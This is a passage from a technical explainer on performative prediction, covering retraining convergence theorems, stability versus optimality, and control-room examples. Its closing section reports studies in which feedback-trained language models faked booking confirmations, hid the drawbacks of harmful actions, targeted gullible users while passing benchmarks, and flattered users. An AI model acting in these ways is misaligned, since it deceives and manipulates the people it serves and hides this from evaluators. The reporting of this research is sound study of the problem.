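Most tools have more than one parameter, and engineers often use other losses. The theorem that Perdomo and colleagues published in 2020 covers these cases. It uses the gradient of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, written ∇ℓ(z; θ). Besides the sensitivity ε, the theorem involves two properties of the loss:

- **γ measures how sharply the loss curves.** A loss is γ-strongly convex if ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² for every case z and every pair of models. In other words, the loss is bowl-shaped, with at least the curvature of a parabola whose second derivative is γ.
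- **β limits how abruptly the gradient changes.** A loss is β-smooth if the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the case z, and by at most β for each unit of change in θ.

If the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and if ε < γ/β, then there is exactly one performatively stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any start. After t rounds,

‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

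Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. In the margin example, the gradient of (y − θ)² is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of change in either θ or y. So γ and β are both 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. If the crew's scatter stays the same, ε is |b|, and the theorem gives the same condition as the direct calculation. With squared loss and a single number to fit, the refitted margin depends only on the crew's average, so changes in the scatter don't affect it.

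Failing the condition is a warning, but further calculation may show that the failure is harmless. Suppose a trial finds a slope of 0.9 between settings of 20 and 25, with a standard error of 0.08. The true slope could be as high as 1.06, so the trial can't confirm that ε is below 1. But if the crew leaves 16 percent at a setting of 20, even a slope of 1.06 would make it leave only 21.3 percent at a setting of 25. Retraining would still bring the tool down into the range where the slope is 0.6.

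### Why the distance shrinks

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the proof, which compares the results of deploying two different models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that engineers get by refitting to the data from θ, and define G(φ) the same way for φ. For simplicity, assume that neither refit is at a limit.

1. G(φ) has the lowest average loss on the data from φ, so the average gradient at G(φ) is zero on those data.
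2. The data from θ differ from the data from φ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. Each unit of difference changes the gradient by at most β. On the data from θ, the average gradient at G(φ) is therefore no larger than εβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. The average loss on the data from θ is a bowl whose lowest point is G(θ). Because its curvature is at least γ, the gradient at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to G(θ).
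4. The lower bound can't exceed the upper bound, so γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ.

When that factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single fixed point. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Setting φ = θₛ in step 4 gives the rate of convergence, since G(θₛ) = θₛ.

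The crew with b = 0.6 provides a numerical example of the steps. Settings of 20 and 15 lead to refits of 16 and 13. On the data from a setting of 20, the gradient at 13 is 2 × (13 − 16) = −6. Its size, 6, equals both the upper limit in step 2 (0.6 × 2 × 5) and the lower limit in step 3 (2 × 3). The theorem's bound is therefore exact for a straight-line response with squared loss.

### What happens without each assumption

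For each assumption they removed, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case where retraining fails to converge. Without strong convexity, even a tiny response to the deployed model can prevent convergence. Their example uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and people who produce y = εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best fit is at one end of the range. If the deployed θ is positive, y is positive and the refit goes to −1. Then y is negative and the refit goes to 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 for every ε above zero, although θ = 0 is stable.

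Retraining can fail in a similar way with absolute error, |y − θ|, which engineers might well choose because extreme shifts affect it less. The best single number under this loss is the median. Suppose a crew leaves either 10 or 20 percent, and leaves 20 on 55 percent of shifts when the tool holds 10 and on 45 percent when it holds 20. If the share changes evenly in between, ε is just 0.1. But the median is 20 when the tool holds 10, and 10 when the tool holds 20, so retraining alternates between the two settings. With squared error, the best number is the average, which is 15.5 when the tool holds 10 and 14.5 when it holds 20, and retraining settles at 15.

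If the loss is strongly convex but not smooth, a kink can have the same effect. Perdomo and colleagues showed this with a form of hinge loss, which is flat on one side of a threshold and slopes on the other. With ε = 0.1, their example alternates between 2 and −5, because each refit moves just far enough to reach the flat part for the current data. Weakening the response to ε = 0.01 widens the swing to between 2 and −50.

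Their example of a response that is too strong for retraining to settle has the same form as the margin example, with squared loss and people who produce y = 1 + εθ. If ε is exactly 1, θ rises by 1 every round and no stable point exists. If ε is greater than 1, a stable point exists, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there.

These examples show that the theorem needs all its assumptions, but a system that violates one may still converge. Neural networks are an important case because their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the predictions even when it isn't convex in the parameters. If the network can closely approximate the best possible predictor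 and people respond weakly enough, retraining converges to a small neighbourhood of a stable predictor.

In return, they had to place a stricter requirement on people's behaviour. They measured the change in data with the χ² divergence, which compares how likely each case is under two models and is infinite if one model leads to cases that the other makes impossible. They also proved that, under their other assumptions, the earth mover's distance would not be enough, because retraining could then alternate forever. Their requirement could easily fail in a control room. If a new version led operators to use switching configurations they never used under the old one, the divergence could be infinite.

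The basic theorem also assumes that people respond to a new model at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an extension in which the data also depend on earlier deployments, and retraining still converges if sensitivity is suitably limited. Slow adjustment can change the outcome. Suppose a crew moves only halfway from its old average to its eventual response before engineers retrain. The crew with b = −1.2 then has an effective slope of 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.1, and retraining settles quickly. The crew with b = 1.2 has an effective slope of 1.1, and retraining still diverges. Retraining less often would give the crew with b = −1.2 time to respond fully, and its swings would return.

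### Alarm limits and missing stable points

If people's response to the model jumps, there may be no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with squared loss and θ between 0 and 1, in which people produce y = 1 when θ is below ½ and y = 0 otherwise. Retraining therefore moves any model below ½ to 1 and any other model to 0. No model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1, although a performatively optimal model exists at ½. The sensitivity has no upper bound because two models on either side of ½ can be arbitrarily close and still produce data one unit apart.

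Alarm limits in a control room could plausibly keep repeated retraining from settling. Suppose a tool forecasts the peak load on a line as a percentage of its rating and raises an alarm when the forecast reaches 95. After an alarm, the crew reroutes power and the load peaks at 80. Without one, it peaks at 100. If the tool forecasts 100, the crew acts and the log records 80. Engineers retrain the tool on that log, the next version forecasts 80, nobody acts, and the log records 100. No forecast can be correct. In the log, the forecasts would be off by 20 points in every round, each time in the opposite direction from the round before.

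Any cut-off that changes what people do can cause a jump like this. A supervisor may have to sign off above a certain margin, a procedure may require action at a fixed loading, and a breaker is either open or closed. A change of a fraction of a percent in the tool's output can move a case across the cut-off.

Differences between crews smooth out the jump, but retraining may still not settle. Suppose the forecasts at which crews act are spread evenly between 90 and 100, so that the average recorded load falls steadily from 100 to 80 over that range. The response is now continuous and a stable forecast exists at about 93.3, but the slope is −2, so retraining moves away from that forecast. From a start at 92, the forecasts run 96, 88, 100, 80, and then alternate between 100 and 80 as before. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that a stable model exists whenever the sensitivity ε is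 finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range. Their result holds however large ε is, but like the 1954 theorem it establishes only that a stable model exists.

### Searching for a stable point past the boundary

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding the stable model that retraining misses becomes PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method of finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A fast algorithm for finding stable models would give fast methods for the whole class, which most researchers think unlikely.

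The precision required affects how close to the boundary the difficulty begins. If δ is the tolerated error in the stability condition, some hard cases have εβ/γ no greater than about 1 + δ/0.0147, which is 1.07 for δ = 0.001. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm for a very narrow band just above 1, with a width of the order of δ⁴.

The result holds even with squared loss and a straight-line response, as in the margin example. That example is easy because it has one parameter and anyone who knows a and b can solve a + bθ = θ. With many parameters and no limits on their values, a known straight-line response normally gives a set of simultaneous equations that a computer can solve quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues consider parameters that each have a lower and an upper limit, which means the algorithm must also find which parameters end up at a limit. Each parameter can be at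 its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, so 20 parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations.

Another proof doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about PPAD. It covers algorithms that can learn about the system only by proposing a model and seeing what retraining would return. In the worst case, the number of proposals such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In a control room, each proposal could mean a deployment that lasts weeks.

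This means no software supplier can credibly promise a procedure that quickly finds a stable model for every strongly reacting crew. It makes more sense to weaken the crew's response or to find the few settings that account for most of it. A loss penalty for moving away from a preset value can also bring εβ/γ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful stable points. For the crew with b = 1.2, adding 0.5(θ − 20)² to the loss would make retraining settle at 26.7 percent instead of 10.

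The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular tool is hard to stabilise. It also doesn't apply to systems below the boundary, where ordinary retraining works. Anagnostides and colleagues left open whether stable points are hard to find in the standard form of strategic classification, and they suspect this problem may be easier.

### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation of a bank that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model. They used a public data set of 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted on a loan. The simulated applicants could change three of the ten features in their records: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. They changed these features by the strategic rule x′ = x − εθ.

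The bank used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default from a weighted sum of the features. The researchers added a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex, with γ = 1000 ÷ 18,357, or about 0.054. Because β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Only one of the values that Perdomo and colleagues tried, ε = 0.01, was below the theorem's limit. They had scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 a change of one unit in a weight moved the matching feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The theorem's guarantee therefore covered only applicants who hardly reacted. Perdomo and colleagues also tracked the model's risk and accuracy through successive rounds at ε = 80, nearly three thousand times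 the limit, if not more. In a smaller version with two features, they plotted the path of retraining, which oscillated when ε was large.

They repeated the test with a method that takes a single gradient descent step after each deployment instead of refitting completely. It also converged for small values of ε, even though every value they tried was above the limit they had proved for that method. The limits can therefore be much stricter than necessary, and an estimate of ε above the limit doesn't mean that retraining will fail.

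Mofakhami and colleagues ran a similar simulation with a small neural network. Each rejected applicant took on the changeable features of another applicant chosen at random. The probability of rejection ranged from δ to 1, depending on the model's prediction. For a network, the theory guaranteed convergence to a neighbourhood only if δ was above about 0.67, meaning the model could change an applicant's chance of rejection by less than a third. Retraining behaved as expected with δ at 0.7 and 0.9.

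Both simulations show that the mathematics works on realistic data. The researchers programmed the applicants' reactions themselves, so neither simulation is evidence of how strongly real people react to a model.

### Retraining on a crew of a dozen

The convergence theorem assumes that engineers know the whole distribution of data that a model produces, but a log contains only a limited sample. For limited samples, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining gets within a chosen distance δ of the stable model with high probability, and then stays close, if ε < γ/(2β) and every round has enough cases. This limit on ε is half the original one. In the margin example, it requires b to be between −0.5 and 0.5, so the result doesn't cover the crew with b = 0.6.

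The number of cases required can also be enormous, because it grows in proportion to (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of quantities recorded for each case. If the log records ten quantities, halving δ multiplies the number of cases required by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The theorem also assumes that the cases are independent, but shifts worked by the same crew tend to be alike. A control room with a dozen crews will probably never meet these requirements if its log is detailed.

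Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later result that restores the original limit, ε < γ/β, for a method that updates the model after every case, in steps that gradually get smaller. A tool that changed after every decision would suit few control rooms.

For a single setting, engineers can calculate the effect of a small sample directly. Suppose twelve crews each work 20 shifts between retrainings, and a crew's margin varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over all 240 shifts has a standard error of 3 ÷ √240, or about 0.19 points. Each retraining adds a new error of this size and carries forward b times the old one. With b = 0.6, the tool's setting eventually varies around 10 percent with a standard deviation of 0.19 ÷ √(1 − 0.6²), or about 0.24 points. With b = 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.44 points. A dozen crews can therefore keep one setting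 close to its stable value even though the general guarantee doesn't apply.

A change in the roster can have a larger effect. If one of the twelve crews leaves and its replacement prefers margins 4 points wider, the overall average rises by a third of a point at every setting. The next version passes part of that rise on to the other crews, who then leave wider margins too. The stable margin rises by 0.33 ÷ (1 − b), which is 0.8 points if b = 0.6 and 3.3 points if b = 0.9. If a settled tool begins to move again, a reviewer should check the roster as well as the model.

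Small samples also make a runaway hard to detect early. With b = 1.2 and a start at 8, the first two changes in the tool's margin are 0.4 and 0.48 points. The error in the difference between two successive averages is about 0.27, so the ratio of the two changes gives almost no information about b. By the time the changes are large enough to measure, the margin may have fallen far. A randomised trial with a standard error of 0.08 would distinguish a slope of 1.2 from a slope of 1 before engineers first retrained the tool.

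### When the policy changes the plant

The theorem treats each case as a separate draw from D(θ). In a physical plant, however, the state at one moment depends on the state before it, and a controller may change that dependence. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, extended the idea of performative stability to this situation. They describe the plant by the equation

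xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Buₜ + wₜ.

Here xₜ is the state of the plant, such as a set of temperatures or flows, uₜ is the control action, and wₜ is a random disturbance. The matrix Aₜ determines how much of the present state carries over to the next step, and B determines the effect of an action. The controller applies a fixed rule to the current state and adds a correction based on recent disturbances, which is determined by its adjustable parameters, M.

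In ordinary control theory, the policy affects the actions but not Aₜ, whereas in performative control the distribution of Aₜ depends on the policy M. Cai and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave, so the traffic no longer matches what the car's designers expected. Something similar could happen if operators changed how they ran a network in response to the advice they received, although this application is an inference.

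A controller is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected total cost under the dynamics that it produces itself. Each time step t has its own sensitivity, εₜ, which limits how far the distribution of Aₜ can move for each unit of change in M. Cai and colleagues proved that there is exactly one stable controller, and that repeatedly finding the best controller for the current dynamics converges to it, if

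Σₜ εₜ(νₜ₊₁ + νₜ₊₂ + … + ν_T) < μ̃.

T is the last time step. The weights ν measure how strongly changes in the dynamics affect the cost at each later step, and μ̃ measures how sharply the total cost curves as the controller changes. The left side corresponds to εβ in the original theorem, and μ̃ corresponds to γ. Changes at early steps have more weight because they affect all the steps that follow.

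How much the early steps matter depends on whether the plant is stable in the engineering sense, which is separate from performative stability. In a stable plant, disturbances die away. For example, a transformer that heats up during a brief overload cools down afterwards. If half of a disturbance carries over at each step, only about 0.1 percent is left after ten steps. If the policy raises the carry-over from 0.5 to 0.6, the remainder is still only 0.6 percent. For plants like this, Cai and colleagues proved that a single stable controller exists if the sum of all the sensitivities is below a certain threshold, regardless of when the sensitive steps occur.

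In an unstable plant, disturbances grow. If each step multiplies a disturbance by 1.1, it is 2.6 times as large after ten steps, and at a factor of 1.2 it is 6.2 times as large. For such a plant, the condition can hold only if the sensitivities at early steps are extremely small. The limit on the sensitivity εₜ is proportional to 1 ÷ (ζᵀ⁻ᵗ − 1), where ζ is a lower bound on the growth factor. With ζ = 1.1 and 60 steps, the limit at the first step is about 3,000 times as strict as the limit at the last. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a plant that exceeds these limits may still have a stable controller, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

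Cai and colleagues tested the results on a simulated investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days and whose policy affects how prices move. They used the same set of sensitivities in increasing, decreasing and random order. The algorithm converged with all three orders when the simulated market was stable, but only with the increasing order when it was unstable.

The paper does not include a test on a physical plant, and its assumptions would be hard to meet in one. The dynamics have to be linear, the effect of each action has to be independent of the policy, and the algorithm has to observe Aₜ at every step. In a control room, Aₜ would have to be estimated from measurements while operators were changing the network.

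## Comparing the stable model with the best one available

If retraining converges, it produces a stable model, but not necessarily the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The example can be solved by hand, and it can also describe an operator who accepts or rejects advice.

### The biased coin as an operator

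Suppose a tool displays a score next to each piece of advice, and the score is its forecast of the probability that the operator will accept. The situation is either routine (x = 1) or unusual (x = −1), and the operator either accepts (y = 1) or rejects (y = 0). The score is ½ + θx, so the single parameter θ sets how far the scores lie from 50 percent. Operators accept with probability

½ + μx + εθx.

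Here μ is the operators' own tendency to accept advice in routine situations and reject it in unusual ones, and ε is how strongly the score influences them. With μ = ε = 0.2, operators who saw only scores of 50 percent would accept 70 percent of the advice in routine situations and 30 percent in unusual ones.

Let φ be the deployed model and write m for μ + εφ. In routine situations, operators accept with probability ½ + m, while a candidate θ forecasts ½ + θ. The candidate's average squared error has two parts, one from the operators' own inconsistency and one from the gap between forecast and behaviour:

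Risk(θ, D(φ)) = (¼ − m²) + (m − θ)².

Unusual situations are the mirror image and give the same value. A refit can't change m, so it sets θ equal to m, and the stable model therefore satisfies

θₛ = μ + εθₛ, so θₛ = μ ÷ (1 − ε) = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25.

To find the optimal model, let the candidate produce its own data, so that φ = θ:

PR(θ) = ¼ − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The slope of this curve, −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ, is zero at

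θₒ = μ ÷ (1 − 2ε) = 0.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.333.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Score in routine situations | 75% | 83.3% |
| Advice that operators then accept | 75% | 76.7% |
| Loss from operators' inconsistency | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Loss from the gap between score and behaviour | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's score is almost 7 points too high in routine situations and 7 points too low in unusual ones, whereas the stable model's scores are exactly right. The optimal model still has a total loss about 2 percent lower, because its exaggerated scores make operators' decisions a little more uniform. Retraining would move the tool away from the optimal model. A refit to its data gives 0.267, the next refit gives 0.253, and the tool is soon back at 0.25.

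### Learning, steering and the distance between the two models

When performative risk is split into learning and steering, the gain over the stable model comes from steering. On the data produced while the stable model is in use, the candidate θ = 0.333 has a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than the stable model's. After the candidate is deployed, its loss falls to 0.1833. This reduction of 0.0111 is due to steering and is larger than the 0.0069 increase from the poorer fit.

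Engineers can measure both terms around any release by computing the candidate's loss on the latest log before deployment and its loss in service afterward. If the candidate does better in service than on the log, it has probably changed the people who use it, though engineers should compare against a desk that kept the old version to check that nothing else changed. A reviewer who saw only the loss in service would attribute the whole improvement to better prediction.

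The same split explains a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that bounds the distance d between the two models. Let L be the maximum rate at which the loss changes as the data change.

1. The loss on the stable model's data is a bowl with its lowest point at the stable model. Moving a distance d away raises it by at least (γ/2)d².
2. The move shifts the data by at most εd, so steering can lower the loss by at most Lεd.
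3. The optimal model is at least as good as the stable one, so the gain must cover the cost, and (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd.

Dividing by (γ/2)d gives

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The bound applies to every stable model and every optimal one, whether or not retraining converges. It is small if people barely react, if the loss barely depends on the data, or if the loss curves sharply.

In practice, the bound is often too loose to show that the stable model is close to the best one. If the coin's scores have to stay between 0 and 100 percent, θ can't exceed 0.5, and then L = 1 and γ = 2. The bound is 2 × 1 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.2, so the optimal score in routine situations could be anything from 55 to 95 percent. The true distance is 0.083. For the margin tool, suppose the settings and the crew's margins both range from 5 to 25 percent. A setting and a recorded margin can then differ by up to 20 points, which makes L =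 40, and with ε = 0.6 the bound is 24 points. That is wider than the whole 20-point range, even though the stable margin in this example is also the optimal one as long as the crew's scatter doesn't depend on the setting. With squared loss, L grows with the largest possible disagreement, so the possibility of a single extreme override is enough to make the bound useless.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an upper bound on the difference in performative risk between the stable model and the best one, under the conditions of the convergence theorem. For the coin, that bound is 0.44, which is more than twice the stable model's loss and about a hundred times the true difference.

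Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an easier quantity to use, performative power, which is the largest average change in people's data that a model's owner could cause with the actions available to it. Multiplying it by a constant L that depends on the loss gives an upper limit on what steering can gain. In the coin example, no permitted θ moves acceptance more than 5 percentage points from its rate under the stable model. Since L = 1, steering can lower the loss by at most 0.05. Engineers could estimate performative power by testing the two most extreme approved settings, and if the estimate were small, they would have little reason to look for the optimum.

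### Operators who become more predictable

A second control room shows how large the effect of steering can be. Its operators have weaker views of their own (μ = 0.1) and follow the score more closely (ε = 0.6). The stable model is still 0.25 (0.1 ÷ 0.4), and operators using it still accept 75 percent of the advice in routine situations and 25 percent in unusual ones. Nobody could use the logs produced under the stable models to tell the two control rooms apart.

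Their optimal models are quite different. In the second room the performative risk is ¼ − 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which keeps falling as θ rises, so the best permitted model is at the limit, θ = 0.5. That model displays 100 percent in every routine situation and 0 percent in every unusual one. Operators accept 90 percent and 10 percent, and the risk drops from the stable model's 0.1875 to 0.10. By this measure the best tool displays complete certainty, because operators mostly conform to it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that performative risk can curve downwards like this even when the loss is well behaved and retraining converges.

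Whether the change is safe depends on whether the advice is right, which the loss doesn't measure. Suppose a later engineering study finds that the advice was right in 75 percent of routine situations. Operators who accept 75 percent of the advice could, at best, be accepting only the right advice, while those who accept 90 percent must be acting on wrong advice in at least 15 of every 100 routine situations.

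Margins can move in the same way. Suppose the crew still leaves 4 + 0.6θ on average, but the variance of its margins is 0.5θ, because there is less to disagree about when the tool holds a smaller margin. Retraining still settles at 10 percent, but the performative risk is (4 − 0.4θ)² + 0.5θ, which is lowest at about 8.4 percent, where the crew leaves 9.1 percent on average. If the line needs 12 percent, moving from the stable model to the optimal one takes the crew from 2 points short to almost 3. If the variance instead shrank as margins widened, the optimum would be above 10 percent, whatever the condition of the line.

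### Whether to look for the optimum at all

Kehrenberg and colleagues consider the optimum typically more desirable than a stable model, because no other model has a lower risk in use. Changing outcomes can also be the purpose of a tool. A school district that predicts which pupils will drop out wants to help those pupils stay, which would make the predictions wrong. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a collision-warning system, which changes its own data for the better whenever a driver brakes in time. If a control room measured loss in minutes of overload, a model with a lower performative risk would mean less overload, and settling for a stable model could leave some avoidable overload.

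The argument weakens when the loss measures agreement with operators, as it does in both examples above. The gain then comes from making people easier to predict. It also requires them to keep believing a score that is wrong by a predictable amount, and a crew that sees a score of 83 percent but accepts 77 percent of the time will sooner or later notice. The basic framework has no memory and leaves this out, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite an extension in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the model and so change its effect.

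Jagadeesan and colleagues found that, within a broad class of assumptions about how people respond strategically to a rule, assuming perfect rationality leads to the optimal rule with the highest social burden. Social burden measures the cost to the people being judged. For operators, the nearest equivalent is probably the time they spend justifying overrides.

The optimal model is therefore worth some effort to find when the loss is based on reference outcomes. An engineer whose loss is based on agreement has little reason to replace the stable model with the optimal one, and would do better to change the loss first.

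### Ways of finding it

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe three families of methods, which differ in what they assume about people's response.

Engineers can search for the best model by estimating the slope of the performative risk. They deploy versions slightly to either side of the current one, compare their losses in service, move in the better direction and repeat. With k parameters, estimating every slope separately takes at least k + 1 deployments per step. The method reliably finds the optimum only if the performative risk is bowl-shaped, which holds for some simple responses, such as one in which every case shifts in proportion to the parameters. The coin's risk is bowl-shaped only for ε below ½, although retraining converges for any ε below 1. In the second control room, this method would lead engineers directly to the tool that displays certainty.

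Small steps also change the risk by amounts that are hard to detect. Going from θ = 0.25 to 0.30 in the first room lowers the risk by 0.0035. For that difference to be twice its standard error, engineers would need about 37,000 independent decisions with each version. At 50 decisions a day, testing this one step would take about two years per version.

Engineers fit a model of the response to data from a few well-separated versions, as they would for the margin tool, and then calculate the optimum from it. Suppose they try θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4 and record 5,000 decisions with each. They would estimate ε as 0.2, give or take 0.06, and place the optimum between about 0.30 and 0.38. These two deployments, with 10,000 decisions in total, give a more useful result than the slope at a single point.

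The efficiency comes from assuming that operators' behaviour changes linearly with the score. If operators discounted any score above 80 percent, a line fitted to their behaviour at 60 and 90 percent would give the wrong optimum, no matter how many decisions were used to fit it.

Kim and Perdomo found that if engineers randomise the predictions, and predictions affect only the outcome, one fitted model can identify the best predictor for each loss in a class of simple ones. Engineers could then reuse the data for a different loss in that class without deploying anything new.

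**Exploring with confidence bounds.** Jagadeesan and colleagues use the fact that a deployment reveals the whole distribution of behaviour, not only the loss. Engineers can therefore compute any candidate's loss on the data from a deployed model, and its loss in service will differ by at most Lε times the distance between the two models. With the coin at 0.25, the candidate θ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on current data. Steering could improve that by at most 1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, leaving 0.20, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875, so engineers can discard the candidate without deploying it. The same calculation rules out everything below 0.05 and above 0.45, and the next deployment goes to one of the remaining candidates.

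The method doesn't require the risk to be bowl-shaped, but it requires a reliable upper limit on ε, and trials on a crew can establish only a lower limit. In the second control room, an engineer who assumed an upper limit of 0.2 would discard the optimum, θ = 0.5. The number of deployments is another obstacle. In the worst case, halving the average excess risk takes 8 times as many deployments with one parameter and 4,096 times as many with ten.

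Similar methods exist for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from the rewards that follow. In performative reinforcement learning, the deployed policy also changes how the environment behaves. Earlier work aimed for a stable policy, but Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, report a provable gap between that policy and the optimal one. Their algorithm estimates slopes from trial policies and reaches the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. It requires a regulariser, a term added to the objective, that outweighs the environment's shift. If operators reacted strongly, the regulariser would have to be strong too, which would presumably pull the policy away from the control room's original objective.

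### On the live network or in a simulator

Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on operators, so we can only infer how well they would suit a control room. Fitting a response model looks the most acceptable on a live network, because it can work with two or three settings already approved in safety studies. But the trial above displays scores that engineers know to be wrong, such as 90 percent for advice that operators accept 78 percent of the time. A control room might reasonably refuse to do this with a confidence score but allow it with a safety margin.

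Slope estimation stays close to the current model, so each step is fairly safe, but a series of safe steps can lead to a model that nobody has studied. The method would therefore need fixed limits and a new review before every step. Confidence-bound exploration is harder to justify because it deliberately deploys models whose effects are uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest, as a direction for research, borrowing constrained exploration from safe reinforcement learning. Until someone develops this, confidence-bound exploration and performative reinforcement learning should be run only in a simulator.

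Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that someone who knows the distribution map well enough to simulate it can train a nearly optimal model without interacting with the real world. Engineers can simulate a power network's flows well, but its operators are harder to simulate. Suppose a simulated crew has μ = 0.125 and ε = 0.5, while the real crew has 0.2 for both. Under the stable model, the simulated crew matches the real log perfectly. The best tool in the simulator displays complete certainty, but with the real crew it has a risk of 0.20, higher than that of the stable model it replaced. Anyone searching for an optimum in a simulator therefore needs to measure the operators' response at several settings, including some near the proposed optimum.

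### Learners that gain by changing their users

Any effect that repeated retraining has on operators is a by-product, because the procedure does not optimize for steering them. A learner whose reward depends on people's reactions after deployment can directly increase that reward by steering people, even if its designers never intended it to.

Krueger and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020. They used the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, and built simple tests of whether a learner would exploit one. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second is a mistake, but it makes the first number perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way passed. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in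 parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, the learners often failed. The loss was the same, but the outer selection favoured learners that had made their own later predictions easier.

In another test, an agent's reward depends on its current move and its previous one. Defecting earns half a point more now, and cooperating earns a full point more at the next step. An agent set up to value only the present should defect. But agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs, even without outer selection. Because each agent rarely changed its move, it learned to attribute the previous move's reward to the current one.

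Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions alter what readers like and which readers stay. With 20 learners and 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training and shifted readers' interests further. The extra shift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60 percent, so the stronger learners were the ones exploiting their influence on readers. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

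These were toy problems, but engineers could recreate the outer selection without noticing. If a team runs several versions at different desks and keeps the one with the fewest overrides, it is selecting for influence on operators as well as for good advice.

Later experiments with language models produced more elaborate behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected conversations with the latest model, had simulated users rate them thumbs up or down, and trained the next model on those ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of task.

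In one task, a software error that users couldn't see prevented the model from making a booking. Users disliked hearing about the error, and within a few rounds the model was generating false booking confirmations. Williams and colleagues then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking. In another task, it left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering, and many more users went ahead. This is steering in the strict sense because the users' actions changed and better ratings followed.

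When only 2 percent of simulated users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The model could identify those users from their messages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model can't detect what users want. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied from 0 to 50 percent the share who secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Half the posts came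 from people the forum had judged to be at fault.

The original model told 34 percent of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left that figure at 34 to 36 percent, and it rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix. The models still distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but they had become more likely to tell either group that they weren't in the wrong. The rise was only slightly smaller for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) than for those who made no request (13 points). When Zhang and colleagues let the model see users' goals during training, it largely went back to targeting, and endorsed validation-seekers at least 96 percent of the time whether or not they were at fault.

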